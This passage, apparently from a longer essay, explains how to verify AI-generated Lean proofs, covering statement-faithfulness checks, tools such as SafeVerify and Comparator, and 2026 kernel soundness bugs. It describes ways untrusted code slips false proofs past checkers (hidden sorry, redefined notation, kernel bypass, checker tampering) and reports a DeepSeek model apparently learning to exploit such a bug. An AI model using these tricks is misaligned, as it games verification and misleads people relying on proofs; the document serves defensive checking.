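Trying to prove the negation finds false statements, such as the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros. This is useful before anyone spends money on a proof, but pointless once the kernel has accepted one, because a sound kernel can't also accept a disproof. At that stage the likely error is that the statement is too easy. One can check for this by running Lean's simplest tactics on it, since a famous conjecture that `simp` alone can prove must have been misstated.

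### Comparing two formal versions

Two people who formalize the same claim independently are unlikely to make the same mistake, and Lean can check a proof that their versions are equivalent. Gomes and Kontorovich wrote another version of the Riemann Hypothesis before Mathlib had a zeta function. It uses a related series, η(*s*) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …, and states that if η(*s*) = 0 and the real part of *s* is strictly between 0 and 1, then the real part is 1/2. The trivial zeros and *s* = 1 are outside that range, so this version needs no separate conditions for them.

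The range has to be exactly right, though. The two functions are related by η(*s*) = (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ) ζ(*s*), and the factor in brackets is zero at infinitely many points with real part 1. If the range had included real part 1, these points would have made the statement false. Loeffler and Stoll think a formal proof that the two versions are equivalent would be interesting, but they did not attempt one.

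A program can look for such proofs. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate research mathematics into Lean. When a theorem already had a Lean version, they used a program called BEq+ to compare the two. BEq+ ignores both proofs and tries to derive each statement from the other with a fixed series of tactics. If it succeeds in both directions, the statements are logically equivalent. If it fails, they may still be equivalent, because the tactics may be too weak to prove it.

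A translation can be provably equivalent to the original theorem and still say something different. Jana and colleagues give the example of a theorem that *n* + 0 = *n* for every *n*, and a translation that says only 3 + 0 = 3. Each can be derived from the other because each is easy to prove on its own. Jana and colleagues therefore reject a match if either statement can be proved alone, unless each derivation actually uses the other statement.

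Any two proved theorems are provably equivalent, even if they mean different things. Once somebody has proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, it is provably equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. A proof that two formal statements are equivalent is therefore good evidence that they mean the same thing while both are open conjectures. Once they are proved, it is better to compare their definitions, for example by proving that two versions of the zeta function have the same value at every *s* other than 1.

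### Translating back and asking an AI system

Most theorems have no second formal version to compare with, but the Lean statement can be translated back into ordinary language and compared with the original. The translator should not see the original, because it may repeat the wording and hide a difference. It should see all the definitions, because a translator that knows only the name `Even` will write "even" whatever the definition is.

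Jana and colleagues use back-translation as part of a stricter test. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each compare the Lean statement with a version in Mizar, an older proof assistant. Each then translates the Lean statement into English and compares that with the English original. The statement passes only if all four verdicts are favourable. The English comparison can catch a mistranslated definition that looks right next to the Mizar version, and the Mizar comparison can catch a wrong quantifier that reads naturally. However, the models can see the English original while they translate.

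With four attempts per problem, the coding system Claude Code produced Lean code that compiled for 92.2% of 771 problems. The code contained a complete proof and passed the faithfulness test for only 41.9% of the 771.

How often such AI judges are wrong is harder to establish, because somebody has to know the right answers. The most direct evidence comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*. Their system looks for errors in written proofs by translating individual steps into Lean, and it uses a result from Lean only if the translation scores high enough for faithfulness. The score is

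√(*P* · *C*) · *H*

*P* measures how well the formal hypotheses match the original ones, and *C* does the same for the conclusion. A language model compares them item by item and scores each item from 0 to 1. *H* is the average of five overall ratings, including ratings of whether the implication runs in the right direction and whether the statement is trivial. Some errors, such as proving the converse, lead to rejection regardless of the total score.

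Two experts then reviewed 135 of the Lean statements without knowing the system's verdicts. They judged 115 faithful and 20 unfaithful. The system had accepted 105 of the faithful statements, but also 13 of the unfaithful ones. About 89% of the accepted statements were faithful, compared with the 85% that accepting everything would have given. Because only 20 statements were unfaithful, the true rate of false acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

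The 13 mistakes were also of the worst kind, since they involved extra assumptions, weaker conclusions, or vacuous or trivial statements, all of which can make a theorem easier to prove. The filter still helped. When Wang and colleagues relaxed it, the system's accuracy at finding the first error in an olympiad proof fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below the 72.3% that GPT-5.4 achieved without Lean.

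Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *MAGENTA*. Their system answers a competition problem and writes a Lean statement that includes the answer. A language model then judges whether the statement matches the problem before the system tries to prove it. On the 30 problems of a 2026 American competition, the system produced proofs for 19 problems with this judge, and all 19 answers were correct. Without the judge, it produced only 11 proofs, and 5 of them were for wrong answers.

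This test counts only wrong answers. A Lean statement can be unfaithful and still contain the right answer, for example if its hypotheses contradict each other, so the experiment probably understates how often statements are unfaithful. Finding no wrong answers in 19 cases is also compatible with a true wrong-answer rate of up to about 15%. Leang and colleagues call their result a "soft certificate", because the kernel checks the proof but a language model checks the statement.

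Smaller judges make some surprising mistakes. Jana and colleagues used the model FormalRx to filter translations for training. Seventy of the translations had the conclusion `True`, which Lean can prove immediately and has no connection to any problem. FormalRx accepted 10 of them. On another set, it rejected 1,395 of the 12,500 translations that BEq+ had matched with the original theorem. It also accepted 2,638 that BEq+ had not matched, but some of those may be correct, because a failed search does not prove that two statements differ.

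Developers have begun to build tests for the judges. *CriticLean* (2025) introduces one that covers many types of translation error and uses both expert review and automated checks. A judge's score on such a test depends on which errors the test includes.

An AI judge is more useful if it has to point to a specific difference between the formal statement and the original, because a bare verdict that the statement is faithful gives a reader nothing to check. If the judge claims that the formal statement fails for *n* = 0, Lean can check that claim.

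### Expert review and shared collections

Experts can recognise what a problem's author probably meant, which no test in Lean can do. Their time is scarce, so it makes sense to review a statement once and let everyone use it. *Formal Conjectures* does this for thousands of problems. Its maintainers also freeze numbered versions, so people can compare provers on identical statements while corrections continue in the main collection. Definitions written for the collection can move to Mathlib, where later authors can reuse them.

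New problems for lean-eval, Lean's public leaderboard, are reviewed before they are added, and solutions are then checked automatically. Preferred problems rely mostly on existing Mathlib definitions, with "a page or so" of additional setup, which also makes them easier to review.

Expert reviewers can miss errors. Loeffler knew the mathematics of the zeta function extremely well and still omitted a condition, and contributors have corrected hundreds of statements in *Formal Conjectures*. A public collection lets other people notice such errors, as Buzzard and Ellenberg did. When an AI company publishes a new statement together with its proof, other people have not yet had the chance to check the statement.

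### How much people still have to read

Every test in Lean compares one formal statement with another. The theorem that ζ(2) = π²/6 is evidence that zeta is defined correctly only if somebody can read the formal theorem and recognise Euler's result. Such tests can let people check a few simple properties instead of a difficult definition, but people still have to understand those properties.

A faithful statement also has to match what somebody meant. When AlphaProof Nexus proved a theorem about real-valued functions, only Ben Green could say that he had meant complex-valued ones. A language model may guess correctly what a mathematician meant, but people then have to decide how far to trust its guess, so at some point a person has to judge whether the formal statement is the one they care about.

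Checking a formal statement by reading it brings back the human reader whom the kernel was supposed to replace. The usual defense is that reading one page is far easier than reading the whole proof. For the Riemann Hypothesis this is clearly right. Loeffler and Stoll's project needed thousands of lines to develop the zeta function, but a reader can check the statement from one short definition and two theorems. This check would be the same even if the proof had millions of lines.

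The reply is less convincing when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Xena gives two examples. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The other example is the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the relevant definitions.

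The 5,600 lines of definitions would fill over 100 pages at 50 lines to a page. That is only about 2% of the imported code, so reading the definitions is much easier than reading everything, but it is still serious work. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups known as the sporadic groups.

He thinks the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If an error in a definition had replaced one sporadic group with a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would not accept a proof of it.

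The argument does not work for errors that make the list too long. If one definition were so broad that every group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivial to prove. Further theorems could rule this out, for example by showing that each sporadic group on the list is simple and has the right number of elements (7,920 for the smallest). Mathematicians could check 26 such theorems much more easily than thousands of lines of definitions, but they would also need tests for the infinite families on the list.

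The Hodge conjecture is still open, so there is no proof of it to provide similar evidence that its formal statement is faithful. Until somebody proves that its definitions have enough of the expected properties, anyone who wants to rely on the statement has to read the 10,000 lines or trust someone who has.

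## Checking that the code proves the theorem it names

Once a reader knows that a formal statement is faithful, they still need to check that the code proves it. Compiling the project and looking for errors is usually enough for people checking their own work, but not when the author is untrusted, because the author has written most of what that test depends on.

When Lean accepts a theorem in the editor, a double blue check mark appears beside it. According to the Lean Language Reference, the mark means that Lean has interpreted the statement using the notation in the file and its imports, and that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms there. An untrusted author may have changed any of these.

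### Missing proofs and added axioms

Lean treats `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof, as an axiom called `sorryAx` that proves any statement. Authors use it all the time in drafts, and Lean prints a warning where it occurs. But a theorem can depend on a placeholder somewhere else:

```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := by
  sorry

theorem main_result : 5 = 2 + 2 :=
  helper.symm

#print axioms main_result
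-- 'main_result' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The proof of `main_result` gets a check mark because it only reverses the two sides of the equation in `helper` and has no gap of its own. In a project with thousands of files, the warning about `helper` may be in a file that nobody opens. The last command finds the placeholder by following the chain of cited theorems.

An author can also declare an axiom openly. The axiom may be false, or it may be a respectable conjecture such as the Riemann Hypothesis, which many theorems in number theory assume. The theorem's statement then looks unconditional, whereas readers would see the assumption if the author had written it into the statement as a hypothesis.

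### Trust in compiled code

The tactic `native_decide` runs a compiled program and accepts its answer, which is much faster than doing the calculation in the kernel. It adds an axiom because the kernel has not checked the calculation. The risk goes beyond occasional compiler bugs because programmers can attach a fast replacement to a Lean function. The compiled program then runs the replacement, while the kernel still uses the original definition. If the two ever return different values, someone can use the difference to prove a false statement.

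Up to version 4.28.0, Lean recorded every such calculation under one general axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`, which showed that a proof relied on compiled code but not where. Since version 4.29.0, `native_decide` has added a separate axiom for each calculation, so the list shows which calculations the proof assumes are correct. The tactic `bv_decide`, which settles questions about fixed-length binary numbers, works the same way. The Lean Language Reference describes `bv_decide`'s use of compiled code as generally trustworthy, because the code it relies on is fixed and Lean's developers have vetted it.

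A reader may want to allow these axioms in a proof that needs heavy computation. Axiom Math's proof-checking service lets users permit every axiom whose name matches the pattern for `native_decide`. But the company's *verify proof* warns against doing this with untrusted code, because an author could give a false axiom a matching name.

### Changed notation and altered libraries

A list of axioms does not show whether the symbols in a theorem have their usual meaning. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, describes a file that redefines `+` on the natural numbers as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because 1 × 0 is 0. The file compiled, its list of axioms was clean, and Lean's own commands displayed the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`. Readers would notice that this equation is false, but they could miss the same trick in the middle of a long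 file, where it could make a hard conjecture easy to prove.

An altered library can change what a theorem means without changing the lines that state it. If a project comes with its own copy of Mathlib in which `Even` holds for every number, any theorem that says a number is even becomes trivial. Reviewers who rely on Mathlib's definitions should therefore download Mathlib themselves.

### Code that interferes with the checker

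The code that Lean runs while it processes a file can do anything the user's account permits. It can add a theorem to Lean's environment, the record of everything declared so far, without sending the proof to the kernel. Niels Voss pointed out in the discussion of Rute's post that such code could also change what `#print axioms` displays, or modify the Lean installation so that it accepts certain proofs from then on. Before Buzzard first tried to compile Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem, he put it in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files, as he explains on Xena.

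A theorem can also bypass the kernel by accident. Rute cites a bug found in 2025 through proofs by an AI model from DeepSeek. The proofs used `apply?`, an ordinary tactic that searches the library for a suitable theorem. Because of the bug, Lean could leave the theorem being proved out of its environment, so the kernel never checked it. People had assumed that bypassing the kernel required special code before the theorem.

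GasStationManager, the username of the programmer who wrote the checking tool SafeVerify, thought the model had probably learned to repeat the trick. With a better checker in its training, the model might have learned real proofs of those theorems instead.

### Listing axioms and replaying proofs

The quickest test is to run `#print axioms` on the main theorem. Any axiom it lists beyond the three standard ones needs an explanation. The command detects placeholders, added axioms and compiled calculations, but it runs inside the same Lean process as the untrusted code.

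The list of axioms a proof uses can depend on the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on a website written by AI agents, gives the example of a one-line theorem about remainders. It used two of the three standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and all three under 4.36.0, though nobody had edited the file. The change came from a different proof, in the newer version, of a minor fact that the theorem needs. Two of the site's 26 Lean files did not compile under 4.36.0. A claim that code compiles should therefore include the Lean version.

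A second tool, lean4checker, reads the `.olean` files where Lean saves the definitions and proof terms it has compiled. It sends the proofs through the kernel again in a new process, without running the tactics, and the kernel rejects any theorem that someone added without a valid proof. According to Reservoir's *Deprecated*, a notice on lean4checker's old page, Lean has included the tool since version 4.28.0 under the name leanchecker.

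Few people used the tool at first. In *CI Lean Environment Check* (2024), Shreyas Srinivas suggested adding it to the automatic tests of the Equational project, an online collaboration in algebra, if the project started to use AI. Terence Tao, a mathematician on the project, replied that he was not familiar with it and asked what it did.

Replaying the stored proofs doesn't show that they include the right theorem. Rute's file passed this test too, because its proof is valid for the redefined symbol. The DeepSeek proofs could also have passed, because replay doesn't check a theorem that is missing from the stored file. The tool also relies on the `.olean` files being well formed, and an attacker could build one that isn't.

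### SafeVerify

A tool needs an independent copy of the theorem statement to detect whether a submission has changed or omitted it. SafeVerify compares the submitted Lean file with a target file that contains the intended theorem with `sorry` as its proof. The user compiles both files and passes the resulting `.olean` files to SafeVerify, which replays the submission through the kernel, checks that each target theorem is present with the same statement, and rejects any axiom beyond the standard ones.

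This catches Rute's false addition. The `+` sign means addition in the target file but multiplication in the submission, so Lean translates the same text into two different statements.

Several of SafeVerify's rules suit programs better than mathematics. It rejects functions marked `partial`, for example, because a function that runs forever could otherwise pass as a correct program. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* lists websites for programming tasks among the tool's users. The tool does not isolate the submission while Lean compiles it, and the instructions on Reservoir suggest that users compile in a sandbox if they are worried about code that modifies other files.

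In May 2025, Rute asked for an official tool that would do all of this. He wanted Lean's developers to treat any failure of the tool as seriously as a kernel bug. By the end of the year, the Lean Focused Research Organization had built Comparator, originally for a series of competitions in which AI systems solve olympiad problems.

### Comparator

Suppose someone offers an AI-generated proof of the theorem about even numbers. The check has seven steps, which Reservoir's *Comparator* describes more technically.

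1. **The trusted file.** The person who wants the proof checked writes `Challenge.lean`, which contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof:

   ```
   import Mathlib

   theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
       Even (m + n) := by
     sorry
   ```

A settings file gives the theorem's name and the permitted axioms, normally the three standard ones.
2. **The untrusted solution.** The other party supplies `Solution.lean`, which states the same theorem and proves it. It may contain any number of extra lemmas and definitions.
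3. **The sandboxed build.** Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox. Code in the solution can run there and read the computer's files, but it can write to little besides the project's build folder.
4. **The export.** A separate program, lean4export, writes out the compiled definitions and proofs in a format that Comparator can read safely. Comparator avoids reading `.olean` files itself, because they load directly into its memory and a specially built one could attack it. It compiles and exports the trusted file before it runs any code from the solution.
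5. **The comparison.** Comparator checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition used in it, are the same in both exports. It also compares the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially.
6. **The axioms.** Comparator lists the axioms that the solution's proof uses and rejects any that the settings file does not permit. This catches a leftover `sorry`.
7. **The kernel check.** Comparator runs the exported solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks, through the separate kernel nanoda.

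The comparison of definitions matters most when the trusted file contains its own definitions. One Lean package contains a result on the unit distance problem, Erdős's question of how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Its `Challenge.lean` defines the number of such pairs, states the theorem, and imports only Mathlib. The solution has to repeat that definition, and Comparator would detect any change to it. According to the package's Reservoir page, readers need to audit only this file, since they can run Comparator on the rest.

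#### What Comparator assumes

Comparator's guarantee holds only if, among other conditions, everything the trusted file imports is trustworthy, including Mathlib. If a reviewer ran the check with an altered Mathlib, both files would use the same wrong definitions and Comparator would find no difference.

The reviewer also must not have compiled the solution earlier without protection, since its code could have rewritten the trusted file. This mistake is easy to make because most people would try compiling the code first. A reviewer who has already done so should start again on a clean machine.

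The sandbox must also be secure. Comparator's sandbox uses a Linux program called landrun, which has a known weakness. The recommended command includes a workaround until Linux 7.1 fixes the weakness.

Some problems require the solver to supply a definition, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. Comparator can check that the answer has the right type and that the proof is valid, but not that the answer is informative. In Reservoir's example, the trusted file requires a proposition equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver can instead submit the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which is equivalent to itself, using the same trick as the restated answer to *x*² = 4. The answer therefore needs another check, possibly by a person.

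#### When people should use it

Lean's developers have gradually strengthened their advice to use Comparator. In an earlier edition of the Lean Language Reference, they recommended it only for high-risk situations, such as competitions with large rewards and marketplaces for proofs. They later added "unaligned AI" to the examples. The newest edition recommends it for any proof that may be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

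Other tools now rely on Comparator. According to Reservoir's *lean eval*, the lean-eval leaderboard gives each solver a workspace in which the solver writes only the proof and may not change the trusted statement or a fixed linking file. Reservoir's *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder* describes a program that grades students' Lean homework and also uses Comparator to confirm its results.

Full checks are slow, though, and a system that tests millions of attempts during training can't easily run one on each. Chris Bailey made this point in reply to Rute, arguing that a complete replay makes sense for a published result but not for an AI training loop. Axiom Math's service trusts Lean's environment so that it can run faster. The company acknowledges that a creative adversary could get an invalid proof past the service, and it recommends slower, isolated tools for untrusted code. Developers can use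 a fast check during training and a stricter one before they announce a result.

### The `lake check` command

Lean 4.35.0 made part of this procedure available as a single command, `lake check`, in Lean's build program, Lake. The command exports a whole project and sends it through leanchecker, which *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes as the official kernel without the rest of Lean around it. Everything runs in a sandbox unless the user passes `--inadvisably-no-sandbox`. The `--paranoid` option repeats the check with four more kernels and a hardened version of the official one.

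The command takes only the project as input, with no separate file stating the intended theorem, so it can confirm that the project's proofs are valid but can't detect that `+` means multiplication in one of them. It doesn't replace Comparator for proofs from untrusted sources.

Its report on axioms is also easy to misread because it covers everything in the export, including Lean's own basic library. Artificial Wasteland describes a run on a project with one theorem that used no axioms, where the report listed all three standard ones. Finding out which axioms a particular theorem uses still requires `#print axioms` or Comparator.

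### Isabelle's counterparts

In Isabelle, only the kernel can create theorems, with the deliberate exception of oracles. An oracle is code that may declare a theorem without deriving it from the rules of logic. Isabelle attaches the oracle's name to that theorem and to every later theorem that depends on it.

Isabelle also has a `sorry` command, which works through an oracle called `skip_proof`. A user can type it while working on a proof, but an automatic build of a project that contains it fails unless the option `quick_and_dirty` is on. Another option, `skip_proofs`, makes Isabelle treat every proof in a project as a `sorry`, which saves time when a user needs only the statements. A reader who receives a log of a successful build should therefore check whether either option was on.

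The proof method `eval` resembles `native_decide`. It runs compiled code and accepts the result through an oracle.

Isabelle's `thm_oracles` command lists all the oracles behind a theorem, including those used by the theorems it cites. It doesn't list axioms added with `axiomatization`, so a reader has to look for those separately. Isabelle files can also contain programs that run during the build, so an untrusted file needs a sandbox, just as in Lean.

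### How many AI-generated results have passed

Nobody knows what share of AI-generated results had passed these tests by November 2026, because nobody had run them systematically. In his 12 November post, Buzzard wrote that people had not yet answered all of his questions about many of the papers in OpenAI's October release. He had no reason to think any of the tests would fail, and anyone could run them.

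Published figures for "results with Lean proofs" do not show how often the code proves the theorem it names. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days after the release that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. People could therefore test 42% of the results, but independent testers may have tested far fewer.

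OpenAI evidently expected people to use Comparator, since the Lean statement for its paper on Lech's conjecture is in a folder called `ComparatorChallenges`. Providing this file makes the test easier to run, but because it comes from the same company as the proof, it becomes a trusted statement only after someone else has read it. For Lech's conjecture, Comparator could confirm only that the code proves Corollary 5.4.

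The table lists the gaps and the tools that catch them. SafeVerify catches them only if the submission has not tampered with the computer during compilation.

| Gap | How it shows | Tool that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| A `sorry` in the proof or in a theorem it cites | `sorryAx` in the list of axioms | `#print axioms`, SafeVerify, Comparator |
| An added axiom | An unfamiliar name in the list | `#print axioms`, SafeVerify, Comparator |
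| A result taken from compiled code | `Lean.trustCompiler`, or one axiom per calculation since Lean 4.29.0 | `#print axioms`, SafeVerify, Comparator |
| An invalid proof that bypassed the kernel | The kernel rejects it on replay | leanchecker, `lake check`, SafeVerify, Comparator |
| A theorem that Lean never recorded | Its name is missing from the compiled file | SafeVerify, Comparator |
| Changed notation | The statement differs from the trusted one | SafeVerify, Comparator |
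| An altered library | Its definitions differ from the official ones | Comparator with a clean copy of the library |
| Code that tampers with Lean or other files | Possibly no visible sign | Comparator, if its sandbox holds |

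## Kernel bugs and the use of several independent checkers

Comparator and the similar tools in the last section all finish by passing the proof to a kernel, so a fault in the kernel can invalidate their other checks. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. In late July 2026, Lean's developers fixed five confirmed soundness bugs in the kernel, all of which AI systems had helped find.

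### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But the disproof was invalid, and *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes its acceptance to two unrelated bugs.

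The bug in Lean's kernel concerned nested inductive types, in which a type appears inside another type in its own definition. Here is a harmless example:

```
inductive Tagged (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | wrap : α → Tagged α n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged Tree 5 → Tree
```

`Tagged α n` is a box that holds one object of type `α` and is labeled with a number `n`. The label is called a phantom parameter because the contents of the box don't depend on it. `Tree` is nested because it appears inside `Tagged`. To process it, the kernel makes an internal copy of `Tagged` in which the box holds a `Tree`, and then checks the two types together. The label 5 does not appear in the contents of the copy, so the kernel never checked that it was a number and would have accepted a meaningless expression in its place. Everything the kernel does later relies on accepted definitions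 making sense, and Kumar's file used a meaningless expression as the label to reach a contradiction.

An author could not have made this mistake in ordinary Lean code, because the elaborator checks the label and reports an error. To exploit the bug, the file had to contain a program that sent the definition directly to the kernel.

nanoda did check the label, but it had a bug in its treatment of projections, which are expressions that take one component out of a structure, such as the first half of a pair. A projection names the type of structure it applies to, and nanoda did not verify that name. The bad expression in Kumar's file contained a projection of this kind. Lean's kernel never examined the expression, and nanoda examined it and wrongly accepted it.

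On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. An hour later Lean's developers had a fix that makes the kernel check phantom parameters too, and they released it the same day. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and its fix was about a week old by then. The disproof had passed nanoda only because Kumar's copy was slightly out of date.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that several bugs came to light at once because AI models had recently become good enough to find them. If the model did use the report, publishing a bug helps attackers target anyone who has not yet updated.

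De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the disproof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both programs current. This advice is sound, but it would not have been enough before the fix to nanoda, when the newest versions of both programs still had their bugs and a file like Kumar's could have passed both.

Some people proposed that Lean restrict the programs a file can run, so that nobody could send such a definition to the kernel. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could get around the restriction by writing Lean's compiled files directly or changing the computer's memory. His argument also follows from the basic design, because the kernel can't rely on an untrusted elaborator to filter out bad definitions.

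### Other faults found in 2026

Patrick Hulin had found a different soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Every variable in a finished definition has to be introduced somewhere in it, as `fun h` introduces `h`. The kernel did not enforce this for opaque definitions, which later proofs can't unfold. Lean version 4.32.1 fixed the bug on 22 July. According to its release notes (Lean, 2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug. Such a program already has simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator.

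After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel for bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The search led to six more fixes, and de Moura published a second postmortem about it on 24 August. The table classifies all eight faults according to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0. The last column assumes that Comparator runs only the official kernel.

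| Fault | Soundness bug? | Could it get a false proof past Comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared variables in opaque definitions (Hulin) | Yes | No |
| Unchecked phantom parameters (Kumar) | Yes | Yes |
| Other missing checks for undeclared variables | Possibly | No |
| An error in the module system | Yes | No |
| Failure to recognise that some universes may be `Prop` | Yes | Yes |
| Clashes with the kernel's internal names for nested types | Yes | No |
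| A missing check on `partial` and `unsafe` definitions | Not known to be one | No known risk |
| Incomplete simplification of universe levels | No | No |

The error about `Prop` is dangerous because Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. If *A* and *B* are both true, then "*A* or *B*" has one proof that uses *A* and another that uses *B*. A function that returned 0 for the first proof and 1 for the second would therefore make 0 equal to 1. To prevent this, the kernel forbids most functions that extract data from proofs, but it can fail to apply this restriction if it doesn't detect that a type may belong to `Prop`.

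nanoda caught all six of the faults from Selsam's search, and an author could reach them only by running a program inside a Lean file. A person who writes ordinary Lean proofs would be very unlikely to exploit any of the eight by accident. For AI-generated files the comparison is less comforting, since a system that tries millions of things may also try such programs.

Some false proofs exploit Lean without involving the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes one that the security company found while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. If someone asks for one byte at a very high position, the function's definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the entire original. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the extract was empty, while `native_decide`, which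 trusts compiled code, proved that it was not. Trail of Bits derived Fermat's Last Theorem from this contradiction in a few lines, and Lean's editor showed the usual check marks.

This is a real case of the danger of compiled replacements described in the last section. The command `#print axioms` exposed it by listing an extra axiom from `native_decide`, and Comparator with its normal settings would have rejected the proof. All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the fault. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch between the two versions of the function five days after the report.

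Lean's runtime system can have faults too. *who watches the watchers* describes one that affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. If a program tried to read the largest number of bytes that a 64-bit number can express, Lean added a few more for bookkeeping, and the sum passed the maximum and wrapped around to a small number. Lean then reserved only 23 bytes, and the data overwrote whatever came next in memory. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the error. The error did not produce a proof of anything false, but memory corruption could in principle change a checker's verdict. The hardened kernel in `lake check --paranoid` reduces this risk by stopping when it detects corrupted memory.

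### The records of other systems

Carneiro writes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 added fast arithmetic for large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in projections to the kernel, mainly for performance, and these features introduced some soundness bugs. The Collatz disproof combined bugs in two of these features, one in nested inductive types and one in projections.

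Rocq, formerly called Coq, has regularly had soundness bugs. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported an average of about one critical bug a year, and the developers keep a public list of them. Many came from interactions between features that seemed safe separately. In 2013, for example, Maxime Dénès announced that Coq's termination check for recursive definitions was incompatible with propositional extensionality, one of Lean's three standard axioms, so a user who added that axiom to Coq could prove a contradiction.

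Isabelle/HOL's best-known case concerned circular definitions. Isabelle lets a user declare a constant first and define it later. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed in 2015 that this allowed the following construction:

1. Declare a truth value *c* without defining it.
2. Define a type *T* whose members are the values "true" and *c*.
3. Define *c* as the statement that *T* has more than one member.

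Suppose a type *T* contains "true" and the value of *c*, where *c* is defined to be true exactly when *T* has more than one member. If *c* is true, *T* contains only "true", so *c* is false. If *c* is false, *T* has two members, so *c* is true. Isabelle already checked for circular definitions of constants, but it missed this circle because it passed through a type. Later versions reject the construction. The kernel's logical rules were correct, but even a small set of correct rules can produce contradictions if the kernel accepts a bad definition.

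HOL Light also had a soundness bug in an earlier version, despite its very small kernel. Separately, OCaml, the language HOL Light is written in, once let programs change a piece of text in place. Malicious code could therefore rename a constant after the kernel had proved a theorem about it, making the theorem appear to be about something else. Newer versions of OCaml prevent this by default. Science News reports that Harrison has checked HOL Light's code with proof checkers.

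The bug counts of these kernels are hard to compare. Lean's five soundness bugs in late July equal about five years of Coq's average, but they came from an unusually concentrated search with new AI tools, and the same effort would probably find more bugs in the other kernels too. Coq's average over several decades also casts doubt on a Hacker News commenter's claim that Lean has had the most soundness bugs of all provers. The stronger pattern is that bugs tend to appear where developers have added features to a kernel. HOL Light's short, stable kernel therefore has an advantage that does not depend on how many people have searched it for bugs.

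### Rechecking a proof with other kernels

If a separately written kernel rejects an exported proof that the official kernel accepted, one of the two has a bug or has reached its limits.

Slides from Lean (2026) list the official kernel in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself, with more on the Lean Kernel Arena website. Anyone can submit a kernel to the Arena, which runs it on valid proofs and on invalid ones designed to expose mistakes, including tests based on the Collatz exploit. One entry on Lean's site, evmlean, runs on the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine. It rejected ten adversarial tests at the right place and accepted two files that looked odd but were valid. Testing valid files matters because a useless checker could avoid accepting false proofs by rejecting everything.

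In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura says members of the Lean community checked OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. The proof has hundreds of thousands of lines. The exported files become a problem for much larger projects, and de Moura writes that the present method will not scale to the libraries of over a billion lines that people are now proposing.

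The website comparator.live now runs nanoda by default, and Lean's developers follow its updates daily. This would prevent a repeat of the Collatz case with an outdated nanoda. It also creates a risk, which a Hacker News commenter pointed out, that an AI system might try to get a false proof accepted by tampering with the checker's distribution rather than finding a bug in it. Updates therefore also need to be protected against tampering.

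### How much a second checker adds

The Hindustan Times gives the usual argument for several kernels, that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is true for accidental errors, but the benefit depends on how the two checkers are related and on who produced the proof. The chance that both accept an invalid proof is

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, if the first has accepted)

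Suppose that each checker accepts one in 1,000 invalid proofs. If their bugs are unrelated, both checkers will accept only one invalid proof in a million. But if the programmers made the same mistake or copied the same code, the second checker might accept one in ten of the invalid proofs that the first accepts. Both would then accept about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many as if their bugs were unrelated.

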